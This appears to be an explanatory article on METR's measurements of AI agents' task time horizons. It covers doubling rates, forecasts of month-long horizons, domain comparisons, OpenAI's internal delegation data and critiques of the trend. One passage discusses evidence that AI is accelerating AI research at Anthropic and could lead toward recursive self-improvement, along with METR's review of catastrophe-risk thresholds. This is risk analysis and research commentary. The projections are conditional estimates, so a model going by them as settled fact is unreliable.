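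Nguyen and Fithian's results also clarify what a doubling means, at least on METR's tasks. They calculated an ability score for each model, on a scale where a given increase multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's horizons. The flat stretch makes little difference because the scores draw on each model's results across the whole suite. Using the earlier slope for GPT-5, doubling an agent's horizon multiplies its odds of success by about 1.76, which raises a 50% chance to 64%. Lewis's doubt about capability in general remains, because the odds of success on a set of tasks need not rise linearly with general capability.

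Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to assume in advance that tasks beyond the current limit of about 30 hours will follow the same line, and they warn that there could be other flat or steep stretches. If TH2's longer tasks contain one, some future doublings will be unusually easy or unusually hard, and the usual checks on a straight-line fit would not detect the stretch.

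## What does the trend imply for real work and for forecasts?

In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues forecast that within five years AI agents would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month, if the trend continued and also held for real software work. They counted a month as 167 working hours. A new employee needs about that long to learn a job and start being useful, so an agent with a one-month horizon might be able to learn the background to a job in the same way.

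METR's central estimate for when AI agents would reach a 167-hour horizon was mid-2029. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour in February 2025, and reaching 167 hours requires 7.4 doublings. At seven months each, the doublings take 52 months, which leads to mid-2029. The 80% interval ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030, though elsewhere in the paper the range extends to mid-2031.

Agents are now ahead of that schedule. If the best of them can handle tasks of about 40 hours, the number of doublings left is:

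log2(167 / 40) ≈ 2.06

That would take about 7 months at the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, and about 14 months at the old pace. Counting from November 2026, agents would reach a one-month horizon in mid-2027 or early 2028, both before the start of the 2025 interval. These dates are for a 50% success rate. The 80% horizons in the 2025 paper were four to six times shorter, so a one-month horizon at 80% would come seven to nine months later at the recent pace.

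The calculation assumes that time horizons keep doubling at the same rate, on tasks longer than almost any that METR has timed people on. Kwa and colleagues thought that changes in computing power, AI-assisted research, and training models specifically to act as agents could alter that rate. Their interval doesn't account for such changes or for the possibility that METR's tasks are a poor guide to real work, and they attributed most of their uncertainty to these two omissions.

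People who share the graph often overlook that last problem. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes a stream of posts that present the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR itself says even an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, partly because most jobs involve dealing with other people.

### Other kinds of task

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examines whether the trend also appears outside METR's own tasks. The researchers estimated horizons for nine existing benchmarks from published scores, without running new experiments. Where a benchmark had only an overall score, they used the slope of the curve from METR's own suite and solved for the horizon that would produce that score. This method is crude, and METR warns that any single result is noisy.

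Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. When agents had to operate a computer through its screen or a web page, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, doubling its horizon about every 20 months.

If agents' time horizons grow equally fast in two kinds of work, even a large gap between them means only a delay. A 100-fold gap is 6.6 doublings, or about two years at 3.6 months per doubling. At the self-driving rate, the same gap would mean a delay of 11 years. The benchmarks don't show which rate is more typical of the work that agents are still bad at, because METR had very few domains with short horizons. It also had almost no data on the main skills of managers and nurses, the two most common highly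 paid occupations in the United States.

A time horizon makes no sense for some work. Models answered questions about hour-long videos nearly as well as questions about short ones, so video length was a poor measure of difficulty. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

### Forecasts that were too low

In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. Seven weeks later she called this much too conservative and raised her guess to over 100 hours. By then, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks in METR's suite that were longer than eight hours, at least some of the time. The work-week horizon reported in November is well above her first guess and well below her second, though it was measured on a new suite.

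Cotra also argues that horizons may stop mattering once they get long enough. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, but they can write a design document for a month-long project and divide the work into tickets, and for a project of several person-years they nearly always do. If every long project is a collection of shorter tasks, agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Agents are also cheap enough, and reliable enough at tedious work, to keep far more detailed records than a human team would.

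She doubts this would fully work. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task. That is about 330 hours, or three doublings from 40 hours, so on this view agents would need roughly 11 more months at the recent pace before they could run such a project alone. A colleague of hers has suggested measuring long tasks by how long a large team would need, which would remove the work that people can do in parallel.

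### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Faster AI research would bring all these dates forward, and METR has looked for signs of a speedup at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks there, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

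AP (2026) reported the result as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR measured only progress on well-specified tasks. Because the 1.9 figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks, it is not independent evidence that benchmark progress carries over to messier work. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

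Some of the strongest evidence is redacted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR as implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to avoid helping other developers.

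In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Messy work and judgment

METR's own experiments give the main reasons for doubting that horizons transfer to ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task was novel, whether resources were limited and whether the environment changed while the agent worked. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. This supports the idea that performance on messy work lags behind, but only for mildly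 messy tasks, since every task in the suite was scored automatically.

Automatic scoring can overstate how useful an agent's work is. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), researchers gave agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and judged the whole result as well as whether the code worked. The agents often wrote code that worked but that nobody could easily use as it was, because of poor tests, formatting or general quality. The agents were from early 2025, and horizons have grown about 40-fold since, so the size of the problem could be quite different today.

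The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues also tested work that depends on judgment. In one test, METR researchers graded new evaluations of AI systems that models had designed. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier, according to Newsroom America. The same article reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The designs clearly improved in METR's grading, but a borderline design may still not be worth using. In another test, models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

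Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming UC Berkeley professor, welcomed the move toward more creative evaluations. He was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and thought a fuller understanding would take much more work. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Reinforcement learning plausibly explains the gap. It has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to use where success is vague or takes months to show, as with choosing a research direction. If this is right, the speed of improvement on METR's main suite is weak evidence of when agents will be able to do research as a whole, because that date depends on the skills they acquire last.

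### What agents do inside OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) published data on real work that the company's researchers had given to agents. The first two rows of the table below show the success rates reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which count a task as a success only if the agent finished it without human help. The other two rows are an illustration, made by placing each group of tasks at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing the kind of curve METR uses through the two points.

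| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this estimate, agents in October handled OpenAI's delegated work about as well as GPT-5 had handled METR's original suite 14 months earlier. The 50% horizon doubled in about five months, somewhat slower than METR's latest trend, while the 80% horizon barely moved. The mix of tasks also changed, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

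Agents' success rates differ widely between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Researchers complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop". When OpenAI sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, researchers credited them to people. Yet they clearly find agents useful. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the median researcher's agent use was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, and the heaviest users' up to $23,000. An agent that fails half the time can still save a lot of work if its output is quick to check.

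### Is the real horizon 33 times shorter?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses these data and similar figures from Google to argue that METR's trend badly overstates what agents can do. Naam finds that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

Naam estimated the longer horizons in these ratios by converting the ECI scores of the models that the companies used into METR horizons; METR did not measure them. Naam also calculated the ratios using the best model available on September 1, which had an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, and got 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes in the table.

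If the ratio of 33 is also based on 12 minutes, the extrapolated 80% horizon is 6.6 hours. Since 80% horizons tend to be four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, that corresponds to a 50% horizon of 26 to 40 hours, roughly in line with the reported work week. The 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would correspond to a 50% horizon of 107 to 160 hours, far more than anyone has reported from METR's new suite. So 33 is a reasonable estimate of the gap at 80% success, and 133 and 177 are probably too high.

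Naam lists three objections. ECI may not be the best measure, Anthropic may simply be far ahead of the other two companies, and some of the delegated tasks may be impossible. A lead for Anthropic could inflate the ratios of 133 and 177, but not those of 33 and 41, which compare like with like. Impossible tasks are a more serious problem. If 10% of the tasks researchers delegate were impossible, perhaps because the idea behind an experiment is wrong, an agent would have to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With the slope of GPT-5's curve, this would make the 80% horizon 2.3 times shorter, but the 50% horizon only 1.3 times shorter. If 20% were impossible, even a perfect agent could only just reach 80%. Impossible tasks may be why the 80% horizon in the table hardly grew, and they make that horizon a poor basis for comparing real work with a benchmark from which METR tries to remove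 broken tasks.

At 50% success the gap is smaller, about 18-fold (METR's 40 hours against OpenAI's 2.2). Much of that could come from how METR and OpenAI count human time. METR times people who are new to a project, whereas OpenAI's figures are estimates of human effort on its own research. If those estimates reflect how long an OpenAI researcher would need, the two sets of figures are not comparable, because contractors in METR's repository experiment took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. At that ratio, a task that takes an insider 2.2 hours would take a newcomer 11 to 40 hours, and the gap could nearly disappear. The experiment covered only a few tasks, so the ratio for OpenAI's work could be well outside this range.

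An employer who wants to replace an experienced researcher should still measure tasks by the insider's time, since the agent would save that time. Naam's warning holds here, and an agent with a 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks may have a 50% chance of completing a task that takes an expert a couple of hours.
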